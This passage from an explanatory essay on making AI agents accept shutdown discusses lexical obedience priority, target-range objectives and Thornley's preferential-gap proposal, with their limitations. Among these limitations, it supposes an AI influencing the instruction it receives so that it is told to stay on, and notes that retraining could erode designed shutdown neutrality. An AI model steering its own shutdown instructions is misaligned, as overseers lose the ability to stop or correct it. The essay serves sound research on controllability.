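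The value of shutting down must therefore depend on the instruction. A large bonus for obeying is not enough, because a sufficiently valuable task could outweigh it. Benavoli and colleagues give the instruction lexical priority over the task, so the AI compares options by obedience first and considers the task only to break ties. After "shut down", stopping might have a utility of (1, 0) and continuing (0, 2,000), so the AI stops. After "stay on", continuing might have a utility of (1, 10) and stopping (0, 0), so it continues.

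This determines what the AI should do once it has an instruction. But an AI that could influence the instruction would prefer to be told to stay on, because (1, 10) is better than (1, 0). The AI may also be unsure what it has been told, and it would then give up any amount of useful work for a very slightly lower risk of disobeying, like the doctor who puts deaths before headaches. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that a preference that depends on the instruction is hard to learn from examples.

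A designer could also replace a single score with a target range for each of several measures. A heating system might aim for an average temperature of 19 to 21 degrees and an average cost below £5 a day, and accept any policy that meets both targets. Such an agent has no reason to push any measure to an extreme. But it judges a gamble by its average, so it might accept a coin toss between 15 and 25 degrees even though it would reject either temperature if it were certain. To prevent this, the designer would need another target, such as a limit on how much the temperature varies.

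### Whether a designed gap would last

Ordinary training could undo Thornley's design. When an agent always knows its situation and receives a numerical reward, at least one of its best policies never randomises. Thornley's training method avoids this by hiding the agent's earlier choices. If a developer later trained the agent in the usual way to improve its performance, the new training would not reward it for keeping the gaps in its preferences.

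An agent might not protect its preferential gaps. An agent that prefers X to Y has a reason to keep that preference, because losing it could lead the agent to choose Y later. But if an agent has a gap between X and Y and comes to prefer X, it will only choose something it was already willing to choose. Thornley acknowledged this as a serious limitation in his discussion of *Why Not Subagents?* and suggested training agents to want to keep their current pattern of preferences, but he wouldn't want to rely on that.

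The agent may have less to fill in than this suggests. Thornley points out that his agents would have complete preferences in practice, because every option they face gives some probability to each length of run, and the stronger rule can rank all such options. They would still not maximise expected utility in the ordinary sense, because they ignore how their actions affect the length of the run. Thorstad's coin example shows that a developer who wanted better average results would have a reason to train the agents out of ignoring this.

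Agents that only partly satisfy the axioms are also hard to predict. Bales notes that one can model an agent without assuming continuity or completeness, but a model with fewer conditions may reveal less about the agent's behaviour. For an agent with several utility functions, Aumann's and Levi's rules permit different options, and neither rule determines how often the agent will choose each option it permits. Wentworth adds that small decision trees, in which the agent knows every future offer, are a poor model of real environments. The theorems that protect agents with gaps in their preferences mostly apply when the agents know what choices they may face, and there is no equally general account of how they behave when they lack this knowledge.
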